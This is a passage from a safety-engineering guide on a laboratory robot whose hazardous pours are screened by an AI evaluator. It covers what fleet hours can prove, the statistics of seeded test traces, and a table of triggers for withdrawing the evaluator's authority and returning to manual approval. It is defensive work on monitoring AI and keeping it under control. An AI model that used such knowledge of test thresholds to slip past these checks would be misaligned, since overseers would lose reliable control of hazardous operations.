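Using operating hours as evidence also requires that staff notice every failure. A hazardous pour may leave no sign if a fume hood removes the gas. If staff notice only half of the failures, three million hours without a reported one support a claimed failure rate no lower than 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators or chance.

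The fleet's average can hide a dangerous site. If 1% of the robots work in chemical stores, they contribute 30,000 of the fleet's three million hours. Those hours alone cannot support a bound below 10⁻⁴ an hour for the stores, which is ten times the SIL 1 limit.

Fleet hours also provide little evidence about the evaluator itself. In the approved design, about 15 hazardous pours would get past the tag reader in three million hours. Even if the evaluator caught all 15, its miss rate could still be as high as 18%, which is too high to justify even the capped credit of ten. A long record without failures can therefore support the claim for the whole arrangement, but the team still needs seeded traces to justify its credit for the evaluator.

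### Restricting and withdrawing authority

The evaluator's authority is its power to let a pour go ahead. When the team withdraws this authority, a person has to approve every pour, but the evaluator can still stop the robot at the hold point. The team can also restrict the authority to certain containers, hazard types or sites.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends giving each monitored condition a threshold, a response, a deadline and a responsible person. The team should agree on these before the robot starts work, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running. For the laboratory robot, the rules could be:

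| Event | Response | Before authority returns |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor announces a change or a check detects one | A person approves every pour | The evaluator passes the fixed set and 29 fresh traces for each credited type |
| The evaluator misses a fixed trace that it used to catch | A person approves every pour | The team finds the cause and repeats the same tests |
| The evaluator misses more than one of 46 fresh seeds of one type | The evaluator loses its credit for that type | A corrected version passes on new traces |
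| A hazardous pour gets through in use | Pours of that kind stop at every site with the same evaluator | The team corrects the cause, retests and recalculates the claim |
| Someone finds an unlisted hazard type | The robot stops tasks of that kind | The team adds the type and tests the safeguards on it |
| Seeding or monitoring is overdue | A person approves every pour | The team completes the missing checks |

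The third rule allows one miss for the same reason as the original test plan. If the true miss rate is 2%, a rule that requires 29 catches out of 29 would lead the team to withdraw the credit 44% of the time. Allowing one miss in 46 reduces this to about 24% and still supports the claim that the miss rate is below 10%, as long as the team fixes the number of seeds in advance.

A hazardous pour in operation calls for a stronger response. At the SIL 1 limit, a single robot working 2,000 hours a year has a 2% annual chance of letting one through, so one hazardous pour is strong evidence that the claim is wrong. A fleet of 100 robots at the same limit would let through about two a year, so one incident wouldn't contradict the claim. The team should still stop similar pours across the whole fleet, because every robot with the same evaluator is likely to miss the same hazard.

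Going back to an earlier version can restore service quickly. The routine in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* keeps the previous rubric for this purpose and requires a manual review before a new one goes live. A robot team can do the same if the vendor still offers the old model and the controller, site and sensors have not changed since that model was last tested. If any of those three has changed, the evidence for the old version is no longer valid either.

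Manual approval should have a time limit, because people who approve dozens of harmless pours will stop checking the containers. If the team can't restore the evaluator's authority within that limit, the robot should stop pouring until the responsible person reviews the new evidence and approves its return to service.
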